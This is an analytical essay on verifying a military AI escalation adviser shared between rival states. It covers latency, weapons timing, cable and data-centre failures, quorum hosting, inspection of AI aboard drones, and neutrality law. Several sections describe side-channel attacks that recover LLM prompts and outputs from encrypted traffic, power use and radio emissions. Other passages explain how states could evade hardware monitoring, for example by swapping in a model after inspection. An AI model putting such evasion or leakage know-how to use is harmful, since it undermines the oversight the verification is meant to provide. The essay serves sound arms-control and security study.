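Real connections are slower, because cables bend around coasts and data waits at junctions. London and New York are about 5,570 km apart, so the minimum is 56 ms, but Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* gives an average of 70 ms for October 2026. For a route closer to the Geneva example, WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Scranton and Lugano* shows about 92 ms between Pennsylvania and southern Switzerland. Routes between Europe and China can be much less direct. WonderNetwork's *Detailed Ping data between Shenzhen and Munich* shows about 257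 ms, nearly three times the minimum for two cities some 9,000 km apart.

A satellite link can be slower or faster than that, depending mainly on the satellite's height. Traditional services use satellites about 36,000 km up. A question and its answer each travel up and down, about 144,000 km in total, which takes 480 ms even at the speed of light in space. Verizon measured 667 ms on its North American satellite service in October.

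Starlink's satellites fly far lower. In North America and Europe, a round trip between a user's dish and the point where Starlink joins the public internet takes about 25 to 30 ms, according to *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025). The delay grows as the user moves away from the ground station. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) reports that the delay measured on an airliner rose from about 19 ms near Tokyo to 86 ms at a distance of 4,900 km.

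The route can also matter for secrecy. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) compares Starlink with ordinary land and sea cables from Oulu, in northern Finland. A round trip to New York took 103 ms by cable and 143 ms by Starlink. Reaching a server in Oulu took 90 ms by Starlink, because the data went by satellite to Frankfurt and came back overland. Such a service could send an army's questions through a country the army had not chosen.

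### Running the model and checking the answer

All these delays are short compared with the time a large model takes to write an answer. Suppose A's adviser produces 50 tokens a second and a typical answer is 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Writing it takes 20 seconds, so even the 257 ms route adds about 1% to that time. An officer then needs about three minutes to read the answer.

Distance matters more if the model has to query A's databases repeatedly. If it sent 50 queries in turn and waited for each reply, the travel time would total about 13 seconds on the 257 ms route and 33 seconds by the slower satellite service. Giving the model one fixed package of reports, as B would want anyway, avoids this. But a package containing one gigabyte of satellite images would take 80 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second, however near the centre was.

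The delay from checking depends on when the check happens. Harack and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after inference. Before inference, the hardware could stay locked until it receives a signed plan that specifies the model and inputs it may use. During inference, the system could enforce rules on data that it will not keep, such as a model's intermediate reasoning. Afterwards, checkers could repeat the whole calculation without delaying the answer.

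If A and B approved a standing plan for the adviser in peacetime, the checks before each calculation could be quick, because an officer would not need B's permission for each question. Repeating the calculation before releasing the answer would add 20 seconds if the second machine started only when the first had finished, but very little if both started together. A cryptographic proof would be much slower, taking 14 to 17 minutes with Sable for 20 seconds of inference.

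The safest choice for A is to receive the answer at once and let B check it later. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could set a waiting period before verification, and that its length might change over the years. The operator would want a long wait to protect its secrets, while the verifier would want a short one to catch cheating. They add that the verifier may have to accept some delay because there might otherwise be no agreement.

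### How much time do armed forces have?

The tightest time limits are in ship defence. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. It detects, tracks and engages them automatically, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes these missiles as seconds from impact and the gun's response as faster than a human's. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* says the gun has a range of just a couple of miles and the fastest missiles travel half a mile to a mile per second. The gun therefore has roughly two to four seconds to stop them.

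Interceptor missiles engage targets a little further away. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds for the Sea Sparrow, an older ship-defence missile, at its best intercept ranges. The crew and computers also need time before launch, but the flight time gives a rough idea of how quickly an interception happens.

The warning time for a nuclear attack depends on where the missile is launched, so the table uses a stand-in of fifteen minutes, the readiness time NATO set for its alert aircraft in 1960. The entries for drones, staff work and logistics are rough assumptions. The third column shows how much of the available time the 92 ms round trip between Switzerland and Pennsylvania would take.

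| Task | Time available | Share used by a 92 ms round trip | Could a 20-second answer help? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship defence | 2–4 seconds | 2–5% | No | Model running time |
| Missile interception | 6–25 seconds | 0.4–1.5% | Rarely | Model running time |
| Drone guidance under jamming | Less than a second per correction | The signal may not arrive | No | Connection |
| Warning of a missile attack | About 15 minutes | 0.01% | Yes | Human deliberation |
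| Targeting staff work | Hours | Negligible | Yes | Human deliberation |
| Logistics planning | Days | Negligible | Yes | Human work and transport |

Even in close-in defence, a single round trip to Switzerland would use only a small part of the time available. But the gun has to keep correcting its aim, and an incoming missile would travel about 75 to 150 metres during each round trip. A small, fast model might manage this in a test, but no navy would accept it in battle, because an interruption of a few seconds could lose the ship. A large model that takes 20 seconds to write its answer would be too slow even if it ran on the ship.

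Distance matters more for guiding drones than for most tasks. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers nearly 3 metres during a 92 ms round trip and 20 metres during a 667 ms one, so an operator using the slower satellite link would steer by an outdated image. Jamming can also block the image entirely. Harack and colleagues note that electronic warfare greatly reduces the range and usefulness of radio-piloted weapons, although some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio.

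The travel time hardly matters for an escalation adviser. Officers would spend most of the fifteen minutes after a missile warning confirming the sensor reports, reading the advice and reaching the person who can give an order. A could save more time by asking for a shorter answer than by moving the machine from Geneva to the next room. A 200-token answer would take 4 seconds to write and well under a minute to read.

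A should therefore choose its connections for their chance of surviving a war, since even the slowest satellite link is fast enough.

### When the connection fails

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, reports around 200 submarine cable faults a year, over 80% of them from accidents involving fishing and anchors. When a cable fails, networks usually send the data by another route. Verizon's figures show that the average round trip between Singapore and Sydney rose from 93 ms in August 2026 to 176 ms in October, yet more than 99.99% of the data packets still arrived. Verizon gives no cause, but a longer route would produce the same pattern. A's officers would not notice the extra delay.

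Rerouting doesn't work if the alternative routes fail at the same time. TechCentral's *The internet has a Strait of Hormuz problem* describes a report in which an international advisory body on submarine cables warned that one accident or political crisis in a narrow passage could disable several cable systems at once. At least 17 cables pass through the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea. Companies keep using the crowded routes because building along an established route costs 15–30% less than opening a new one. In February 2024, a cargo ship crippled by a Houthi missile dragged its anchor across the seabed and cut three cables in the Red Sea. Permit delays held up the repairs for months.

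The number of cables on a map can therefore falsely reassure A. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reports that the five established cables through the strait lie close together on one path, because past permits favoured Omani waters. Fighting has also kept repair ships from reaching a faulty cable in the Red Sea. Repairs have slowed even in more ordinary conditions. Digital Watch's session summary *Setting the Scene* puts the longest delay on record at 947 days and says that repair times have doubled since 2012, which it attributes to regulation and permits.

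Some states may be preparing to cut cables. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) recounts how Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and disrupted a covert Russian exercise in Arctic waters that spring. TechCentral adds that the world's cables are splitting into American and Chinese networks, which makes cooperation on repairs harder. A neutral centre serving both the United States and China would need good links to both networks.

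An attacker could disrupt communications without touching a cable, by jamming the satellite link, flooding the centre's connection with junk traffic or breaking into the equipment that directs the data. B would have a motive to do this just before an attack, and A could not easily tell whether B or an accident was responsible.

A hall on A's own territory avoids most of this risk. If the link to B failed, the adviser could keep answering while the boundary device stored its fingerprints and sent them when the link returned. B would have to decide how long an outage it could tolerate, because A could cut the link deliberately to hide a change of model.

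### Four sites, three votes

If A and B still want to host the adviser abroad, they could put copies of it in several countries to guard against broken connections and a dishonest host. A would send its question to four sites and act on an answer only if at least three sites agreed on it.

At least four sites are needed to tolerate one dishonest site without needing every site to be reachable. Any two groups of three out of the four have at least two sites in common. If only one site is dishonest, at least one of those two is honest, and it will not endorse two conflicting versions of the question, the model or the answer. With three sites and a majority of two, two groups might share only the dishonest site, which could tell each group something different. Requiring all three sites to agree would prevent that, but then any one of them could block the answer by not responding.

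Under the general rule in computer science, tolerating f dishonest sites takes 3f + 1 sites, of which 2f + 1 must agree. If A feared that B controlled one site and had bribed the staff of another, f would be 2, so A would need seven sites and five matching answers.

Suppose each site is reachable with probability p, independently of the others, and every reachable site gives the right answer. The chance that at least three of the four respond is

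P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The first term covers the four ways exactly one site can fail to respond, and the second covers all four responding. With p at 0.95, the result is 0.171 + 0.815, or 98.6%. With p at 0.70, it is 0.412 + 0.240, or 65%, which is worse than the 70% from relying on one site.

| Each site reachable | One site | Three of four | Five of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
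| 95% | 95% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% | 23% |

Under the agreement requirement, four sites give A an answer more often than one site would only if each responds more than about 77% of the time. Below that rate, the requirement blocks more answers than the extra sites add. If A accepted the first response from any site, four sites that each respond 70% of the time would give it an answer more than 99% of the time, but one dishonest host could then mislead it.

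At 95%, A's officers would get no answer to about 22 of their 1,560 questions a year, compared with 78 at a single site. In peacetime they could tolerate that by asking again an hour later, but in a crisis a missing answer would be most likely and they couldn't wait an hour.

The sites would also have to produce matching answers, so A would have to remove any rounding differences between them. Waiting for the slowest of three replies and comparing the answers would probably add less than a second.

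The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. Suppose that on one day in ten during a war, an attack on A's communications centre cuts A off from all four sites. Even if each site is reachable 95% of the time on the other days, the group answers only 0.9 × 98.6%, or about 89%, of the time. Adding sites abroad would not prevent these outages, because the fault is at A's end.

A recent attack on commercial data centres shows how an enemy can make separate facilities fail together. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each region into data-centre zones with their own power, cooling and networks, so that the region can survive the loss of one. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in its United Arab Emirates region at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes also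 damaged a site in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, but AWS declined to comment on that claim.

In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS acknowledged in September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers are responsible for keeping a remote backup.

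A and B could easily replace lost weights, because both would have copies of the disclosed model. Lost records would do more harm. If the only log of A's questions burned with the centre, B could never check the answers that A received in the last days before the war. Both states would need to keep the fingerprints at home, and A would need to store the full record in more than one place.

Sites on different continents would be harder to strike at the same time than zones in one region. But B knows where all of them are and needs to take only two of the four offline to stop the adviser. For A, this is the strongest objection to requiring agreement among hosted copies. A's officers would need a way to carry on without the machine, or a local copy that B can monitor.

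### AI aboard weapons

A drone under jamming or a gun with two seconds to fire must carry its own AI, so the computer leaves the guarded building with the weapon. Harack and colleagues divide the life of such a system into developing the model, installing it in the hardware, and activating it in use. Custody could cover installation fairly well, but soon afterwards B can no longer observe the weapon.

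In the least speculative version that Harack and colleagues describe, A would bring its drones to a facility that both sides had inspected. Technicians would load the agreed model while B's inspectors confirmed its hash. A chip in the drone would then encrypt the model with a secret key unique to that chip and report a fingerprint of the encrypted file. B could later check this fingerprint on a drone chosen for reinspection, or perhaps on recovered wreckage, without being able to read the model. B would already have seen a fully disclosed model, but A would still want to hide it from anyone else who found the wreck. No such hardware or facility is known to exist. Harack and colleagues think developing it might take several years of focused effort, and they call its feasibility very uncertain.

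Even a perfect installation leaves what they call the software update problem. A can load a different model once the inspectors have gone. A ban on changes would solve this for B, and the drone's hardware might one day enforce the ban by refusing to run any other model. But armed forces update software often. If B changed its jamming or decoys, the ban would leave A's drones with a model trained for the old ones.

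Loading every update jointly would quickly become impractical. If A had 500 drones and updated them every two weeks, inspectors would have to witness 13,000 loadings a year, or about 36 a day, and each drone would have to leave its unit for the facility every time. A could instead ask B to license each update remotely, if chips that could reliably enforce such licences became available. But the requests could reveal military information. If A requested a licence for an update that taught the drones to ignore B's new decoy, B would learn that the decoy no longer worked and could delay its approval while it built another.

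Monitoring the drone between updates is no easier. CSET proposes comparing hashes of its software over time, or attaching a sensor that monitors the faint radio emissions of a running processor for unexpected changes. It concedes that a determined, well-funded state could probably deceive such methods. Harack and colleagues consider the emissions idea very speculative and doubt it would work against a government trying to fool it. The sensor would also detect nothing from a drone in storage, because the processor has to be running.

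A could offer to limit the weapon itself. It might show that the onboard AI has no connection to the trigger, or that the chip has too little memory and power for full autonomy. A software update alone would not remove such a limit. A computer elsewhere could still send the order to fire, but the weapon would then have to stay in contact with it, and jamming could break that contact. The obstacle is that inspectors checking the trigger would see many details of the weapon's design, and Harack and colleagues warn that an enemy could use almost any such detail to devise a countermeasure.

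Another possibility is to check after the fighting how A used the weapon. The drone would log its inputs and decisions, and A would send B fingerprints of the logs in daily or weekly bundles that did not reveal how many drones it had. A neutral body could examine the full logs even years later, which might still deter some misuse. But a long mission could produce more data than a drone can store, and a drone that explodes destroys any log it has not transmitted. A chip with built-in rules could act sooner by shutting the weapon down when it broke them, but few armed forces would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

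These problems explain why Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons so much lower than rules on data centres. They expect verifying the weapons rules to remain very difficult politically even if the technology improves. A and B might therefore agree to guard their escalation advisers and leave the weapons out. B would then know which model was advising A's commanders, but not which models were steering the missiles those commanders might launch.

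## Could the machine be watched without giving away military secrets?

A's commanders might accept guards around their escalation adviser but refuse any equipment that could reveal the adviser's inputs to B. Similar fears have obstructed inspections before. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept hindering United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried that they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. They add that an inspection gives away no secrets if the rival's spies already know everything it would reveal. A therefore needs to worry only about what B could learn through custody but not by other means.

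### What there is to learn

Disclosing the model makes A's remaining secrets easier to exploit. B has its own copy, so if it steals a question, it can work out the answer. A stolen answer also narrows down the question, because B knows which conditions lead to which recommendation. The questions would matter long after the crisis, since they show what A's sensors can detect and which of B's units the sensors have missed.

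| Secret | Where it could leak | Who is best placed to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and targets | The questions, while the chips work on them | The custodian, who stands next to the chips |
| Advice | The answers, in memory or on their way to the officers | The custodian |
| Any undisclosed weights | The chips' memory, power use and radio emissions | The custodian, or the verifier through sensors on the racks |
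| Tempo of operations | The number, size and timing of messages, and the power use | The host, if it supplies the cables and electricity, and the verifier through the fingerprints |
| Location of a hidden machine | Its tamper sensors and the timing of its replies | The verifier |

Under joint guard, B is one of the custodians, so A has to assume that anything a custodian can learn will reach B.

If A has withheld its weights, their size helps to protect them. Stealing a large model over the kilobit-per-second channel would take about 200 years, as long as smuggling one in. But the same channel could send a 6,000-character crisis report in 48 seconds, so limits on leakage that make stealing a model impractical may do little to protect the reports.

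B could work out the tempo of A's questions from even less information. A's officers ask about four questions on an ordinary day. If the boundary device sent B 50 fingerprints before dawn, for 25 questions and 25 answers, B would know that something had alarmed A and might put its own forces on alert. To prevent this, the device could combine each day's fingerprints into one and send it at noon. It should also add a random number to each item before computing the fingerprint, so that B can't compute the fingerprints of likely answers and look for a match.

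### Reading encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a message's contents, but usually not its length or timing. Many chatbots send each token as soon as they produce it, so an eavesdropper sees small packets whose sizes follow the lengths of the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used this pattern to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

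In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on a single topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. On a measure that rewards finding the right conversations without raising false alarms, the software scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for the most resistant one.

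They also projected how well an eavesdropper could use the software to find one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, it would find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about this projection, which extrapolates from much smaller tests. B's task would also be different, because B would already know that nearly everything on A's line concerned a crisis and would want to know which kind.

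In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) study something closer to that question. Using only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets, they sorted questions into six categories, such as mathematics and coding, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten models was answering. When several AI agents worked together on a task, they could tell which of ten kinds of task it was with up to 90.7% accuracy.

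These tests favoured the attacker, who knew all the possible categories in advance and had labelled examples of each. The single-model tests used only 60 different questions and fairly small models. An ordinary spy would struggle to get labelled examples of a military adviser's traffic, but B could make its own by running the disclosed model on thousands of invented crises and recording the packets. It could then train its software on them. Disclosure would therefore give B much of the advantage the attacker had in these tests.

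Commercial defences have helped only partly. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding to each token, sending tokens in groups of five, and mixing in fake packets. On some models, each defence lowered the eavesdropper's score by only about 4 or 5 percentage points. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the others they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, which the researchers think probably makes the attack impractical for now.

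A could use a stronger defence, because its officers don't need to watch the words appear. The adviser could finish its answer, pad it to a standard length and send it at a fixed time. To hide how often officers ask questions as well, A could send a question every 30 seconds, day and night, using dummy questions when nobody had a real one. An officer would wait 15 seconds on average for the next slot. If A padded every question to one megabyte, this would take only about 0.27 megabits per second. Padding every question to a gigabyte, to allow for satellite images, would take about 270 megabits per second, so A might prefer to send text.

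The adviser would then answer 2,880 questions a day, nearly all of them dummies. At 20 seconds each, the racks would be busy for 16 hours a day. B's checkers would not have to re-run all of these questions, because a checking computer that has the full record could recognise a standard dummy question and confirm that the answer was the standard one.

### Power, heat and radio noise

A chip's power use rises and falls with its calculations. In *Energon* (2025), researchers used a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and to work out details of its internal structure, such as the number of attention heads. They did this with an ordinary user's access to the machine. This would matter to A only if it had kept the model's structure secret.

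Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can, under certain conditions, let someone extract data even from a chip that uses confidential computing. They consider this infeasible with aggregated readings, such as a total for the whole hall. A total would still show roughly how much computing A was doing, and so whether its officers were unusually busy, unless dummy questions kept the load steady.

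The most detailed results come from radio emissions. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran a model with a billion weights on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. They held a probe against the circuit board, under the processor, and trained software to recognise the signals that accompanied 50 medical and privacy-related words. In 97.2% of cases, the software correctly identified which of these words the model was producing. For words outside the training set, its top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possible tokens, included the correct one 67% of the time. The researchers could also recover the general meaning of users' prompts.

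A rack of 50 large chips would probably be much harder to read than one small processor running at a fixed speed. But custody could bring B's sensors closer to A's chips than a spy would normally get. An antenna that B fixed to a rack to detect tampering might also pick up the signals that Alhalawani and colleagues measured. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between each group of racks and other equipment. Baker and colleagues want network recorders and power sensors to be extensively vetted and strictly limited in what they can do.

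A may not want to block every such signal, because the same readings could show B that A is telling the truth. If A reports that its racks were idle overnight, a power meter can support the claim. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest treating detailed readings like any other secret record, so that a checking computer could compare them with A's account without showing them to B.

### Finding a hidden container

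A container in a secret location has to keep sending B confirmation that nobody has opened it, and these messages could help B find it. Harack and colleagues describe how B might trigger a minor earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and look for signs of it in the container's sensor readings. Any reading with an exact time could be used this way.

Tremors cross the Earth's crust at roughly 6 km a second. If the container shakes 50 seconds after a tremor starts at a known place, it lies on a circle with a radius of about 300 km around that place. A second tremor elsewhere gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which point is right. B might not have to cause the tremors, since natural earthquakes would work as well.

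The accuracy of the location depends on the accuracy of the timing. Readings timed to within a tenth of a second would place the container within about 600 metres of each circle, but an error of a minute would increase that to 360 km. An electromagnetic pulse travels at the speed of light, so B would need readings timed to within a millionth of a second to get within 300 metres. Less precise timing could still help B if only containers near the pulse detected it.

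The timing of replies to B's random challenges can also reveal information about the container's location. If a reply arrives 6 milliseconds after B sends the challenge, the container can be at most 900 km away, because neither signal can travel faster than light. A can hide the distance by holding every reply until exactly one second after the challenge. B would still notice within seconds if the replies stopped.

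Harack and colleagues suggest dealing with the tremors by shielding the container from sound and radio waves, using less sensitive sensors and blurring the times of events. They would also pass all the data through a program that reports only whether the container is still sealed. A would examine the program's code for tricks first. They don't expect any of these remedies to be perfect. A less sensitive accelerometer might miss someone drilling carefully into the container, and hourly reports could leave A alone with the open racks for up to an hour. Even a one-word alarm could be useful to B, because a tremor strong enough to set it off would show that the container was nearby.

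### Letting out only a yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1990s. They can check that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier solves this by putting the detector and a small computer in a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, lights a green or red lamp and deletes the data.

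The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed this approach in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The aim was to let inspectors confirm that a container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium without learning the plutonium's shape or exact composition. American laboratories demonstrated a working system to Russian specialists in 2000, but the two governments never put one into regular use.

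Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007 and jointly built an information barrier from deliberately simple parts. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power and guarded a mock weapon while British specialists played the inspectors. The project showed that a state with nuclear weapons and one without could develop such equipment together while protecting secrets. But the two countries are allies, and no real treaty was at stake.

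For A's adviser, the green lamp would mean that a second machine had re-run the week's questions and got the same answers. Re-running them is a much bigger job than measuring plutonium. The barrier would have to enclose the fast chips that do this work, and only the simple device that compares the answers would be connected to the lamp.

### How much can one bit a day reveal?

If the lamp shows one verdict a day and B has no other channel, B learns at most 365 bits a year. That is about 45 characters of ordinary computer text, far too little for even one crisis report.

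B would usually learn less, because it can predict most of the verdicts. If the lamp is green with probability p, each verdict tells B on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With p at 0.5, H is 1. With p at 0.99, it is only 0.08, or about 29 bits in a year.

The limit offers little protection if B can choose the questions. Suppose A has hidden a container somewhere in a country of 9.6 million square kilometres, about the size of China. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the area left to search, and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, so 24 answers are enough to find the right square kilometre. A must therefore make sure that the lamp shows only whether the running model was the disclosed one, as agreed, and that nobody can slip another question into the checking program.

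The lamp's timing could carry information too. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a program that chose which second to light the lamp could send another 16.4 bits with each verdict, or about 6,000 bits a year. Fixing the time at noon would close that channel. A rigged checker could also send a message through deliberate faults, such as crashing whenever it found a certain place name. A and B could agree on how many unexplained faults to tolerate before stopping to investigate.

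### Split keys, delays and human judges

In a neutral data centre, A also has to stop anyone from walking out with a disk. Harack and colleagues suggest a gateway that uses two keys, one held by each rival, to encrypt everything leaving the building. Neither rival could read a copy without the other's help, and a host that seized the files could not read them either. Neutral parties could hold further keys.

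Requiring both keys works much better for stored records than for the adviser's answers. If reading an answer took both keys, A's officers would need B's cooperation in the middle of a crisis with B. Answers would have to leave the machine readable with A's key alone, and the hardware would have to make sure that nothing else did.

Encryption that works today may also be broken later. A host could copy all the traffic now and keep it until someone builds a quantum computer able to decrypt it, perhaps decades later. Harack and colleagues note that encryption designed to resist quantum computers already exists, but most systems don't yet use it. A would need it for information that must stay secret for decades, such as the range of a radar that will be in service for 30 years.

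Delaying the checks would protect secrets that soon lose their value. A's troop positions may be worthless to B after a month, so A could send the fingerprints at once but let the checkers see the records only after 30 days. The fingerprints would stop A from rewriting the records before then. But during those 30 days, A's officers would receive about 130 answers that nobody had checked. A and B could agree on a longer delay for the few records that describe how well A's sensors work, and a shorter one for the rest.

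Human judges who report only yes or no are a bigger risk than the lamp, because they remember what they read. Harack and colleagues suggest showing judges the most sensitive material early in their term and less important records afterwards, so that they could do useful work while still under restrictions. A would have to approve each item before a judge saw it. How a judge should send out the single bit is still an open question, though Harack and colleagues suggest using more than one method.

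### Who monitors an isolated building?

The safest place to check A's records is a building with no outside connections. Couriers could bring in the encrypted records and deliver the keys separately. Such a building is still hard to secure, because radio signals, sound and staff can all carry secrets out.

Isolation would also make the building hard for B to monitor, because an alarm that reaches B is itself an outside connection. Harack and colleagues don't solve this problem, but they note that a building with a cable can avoid it by allowing only certain kinds of outgoing message and controlling them closely.

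B could instead rely on inspectors working eight-hour shifts inside. Each returning team could report whether the equipment was intact, but the news could be eight hours old. That delay might be acceptable in a building used to check last month's records, since eight hours would add little to the 30 days. The inspectors could also carry secrets out in their heads.

A hall that runs the adviser needs a faster warning, so A and B would probably have to accept a cable. It could carry one short all-clear message every second, and B would treat a missing message as an alarm. A would want every message to have the same length and arrive exactly on time, so that neither length nor timing could carry other information.

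### Whose equipment?

Someone still has to build the device that sends the message. A will fear that a device built by B leaks secrets, and B will fear that one built by A always reports that all is well. Nuclear specialists face the same conflict over information barriers. The owner of a warhead won't let inspectors take the measuring equipment away afterward, because it may have stored some of the data, and the inspectors won't trust equipment that the owner has held alone.

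One answer is to build, say, 20 identical boxes. B picks one at random for the measurement and takes several others home to dismantle, so A cannot know in advance which boxes B will examine. The box used for the measurement always stays with A because it has been exposed to the secret. This works well for simple electronics that an examiner can fully understand, but much less well for an advanced chip.

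The alternative is to use two devices and trust neither. B's device would write the message, and A's would send out a fresh copy at the agreed time, which would remove anything B's device had hidden in the strength or timing of its signal. B's device would also receive a copy of what A's had sent, so it could stop the messages if A's device altered one. Harack and colleagues ask whether the same approach could work for recording traffic, with two or three independently designed devices producing matching fingerprints and only A's keeping the full text. They leave open whether such equipment could keep up with the fastest networks.

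### The verifier has secrets too

B would want to keep some of its test questions secret, because A could train the model to give reassuring answers to any it had seen. Harack and colleagues would make the checking equipment as open as possible, perhaps even offering outsiders rewards for finding flaws.

When A has disclosed the whole model, B can avoid most of this problem by running its tests at home on its own copy. But if A has withheld the weights, B's tests must run on them inside a machine that hides the tests from A and the weights from B. A has reason to fear such tests, because even a yes or no answer can reveal a military secret. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can recognise a certain camouflage pattern, which would tell B whether its tanks could hide from A.

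A could refuse to run any test it hadn't read, but B's tests would then no longer be a surprise. Instead, a neutral state's experts could read the tests and confirm that they concerned only the agreed rules. Or A could write a program to screen the tests and keep it secret until B had committed to them with a fingerprint, so that B could not tailor the tests to pass. A would need a new screening program for each set of tests, because B could study the old one after A revealed it.

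The screening program might itself be designed to copy B's tests, so someone would have to check it too. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this checking could go on forever and do not claim to have solved the problem. They expect embarrassment to impose some limit, since a state that refused an obviously harmless test would seem to be hiding something. B could exploit that as well, by submitting a test that looked harmless to everyone except the few people in A's government who knew what it would reveal.

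## Could a neutral state host the machine during a war?

Suppose A and B have each installed their adviser in a data centre in a neutral state, C, and then go to war with each other. C wants to stay out of the war, and international law may require it to shut the data centre down as soon as the war begins. A data centre on A's own territory would not have this problem.

The main treaty on what C may do is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V. Its drafters had telegraph cables and early radio stations in mind. The United States ratified it in 1909. It applies only if every state in the war has joined it, but lawyers generally regard its main rules as customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined.

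### The ban on military stations

Article 3 forbids a belligerent (a state at war) to set up a radio station on neutral territory, or any "other apparatus for the purpose of communicating with belligerent forces". It also forbids a belligerent to use a station it built there before the war, if the station was built for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages. Article 5 obliges the neutral state to prevent both. But under Article 8, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph cables, telephone cables or radio equipment owned by the state, companies or private individuals.

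Cordey and Kohler (2021), in *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, find general acceptance that belligerents may not put military communication hardware on neutral soil. They find much less agreement on how the old rules apply to data crossing computer networks.

On a strict reading, A's racks fall under the ban. They receive reports from A's forces, send recommendations back to A's officers and serve no public customers. C would have to stop A from using them.

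A more lenient reading is that the racks only calculate, while the communication runs over a public cable, which Article 8 lets C leave open. Supporters could add that Article 7 allows a neutral country's companies to sell arms to a belligerent, so it would be odd if C could let a company ship 5,000 AI chips to A but had to stop A from running them in C. But the convention draws the same line for ordinary weapons. C may let a company export rifles to A, yet Article 2 forbids A to move a convoy of them across C. The drafters cared about how belligerents used neutral territory, which favours the strict reading.

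The answer could depend on who owns the centre. The rule on stations established before the war covers only those that belligerents set up. If C or a neutral institution built the centre and A only rented space, A could argue that the rule does not apply. Cordey and Kohler summarise the 1907 rules as requiring a neutral state to restrict military networks that belligerents build, but not public networks. A closed military centre with a neutral owner fits neither category, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy. Cordey and Kohler warn that people can use analogies to defend an outcome they already wanted.

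The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding study by a group of legal experts, applies the law of neutrality to computers. Under its rules, a neutral state may not knowingly let a belligerent conduct hostilities from computers on its territory. A cyberattack launched from C would clearly count as hostilities. An escalation adviser is harder to classify, because it launches nothing and officers give the orders. B could reply that an army's headquarters takes part in hostilities without launching anything itself. The manual's definition of neutral infrastructure also does little to help A, because it includes civilian equipment on neutral soil that a belligerent owns but does not mention military equipment.

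Cordey and Kohler found that by late 2021 only six states had published views on neutrality in cyberspace, and that those views were fairly superficial. They knew of no public case of a state applying the rules. China, Russia and Cuba disputed whether the wider law of armed conflict applied to cyberspace at all. If B were China, C could not assume that B read the law the same way.

### Would it help to host both sides?

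On the strict reading, C would be allowing two breaches instead of one if it hosted both advisers on equal terms, because Article 3 of the convention forbids every belligerent to use such a station. Article 9 requires a neutral state to be impartial in any restrictions it chooses to place on arms exports and public networks, so on the lenient reading C could leave both advisers running or close both, but could not close only one.

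A rule that applies equally to both sides may still affect one more than the other. If A consults its adviser 30 times a week and B has stopped using its own, closing the centre hurts only A.

B's consent is a better argument than equal treatment. The ban protects each belligerent from a neutral state that helps its enemy, and A, B and C could agree in peacetime that hosting both advisers does not count as such help. States have made such arrangements before. Cordey and Kohler mention the Panama Canal. A 1903 treaty declared the canal's zone permanently neutral, and the United States and Panama confirmed the canal's neutrality in 1977. Warships of all nations may pass through it, even in wartime. But an agreement binds only the states that sign it, so an ally of B that joined the war could demand that C shut down A's adviser.

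Permanently neutral states such as Switzerland and Austria have an extra duty, even in peacetime, to avoid commitments that would make it impossible to stay neutral in a war. They seem like natural hosts, but they would probably need a clear right to close the centre.

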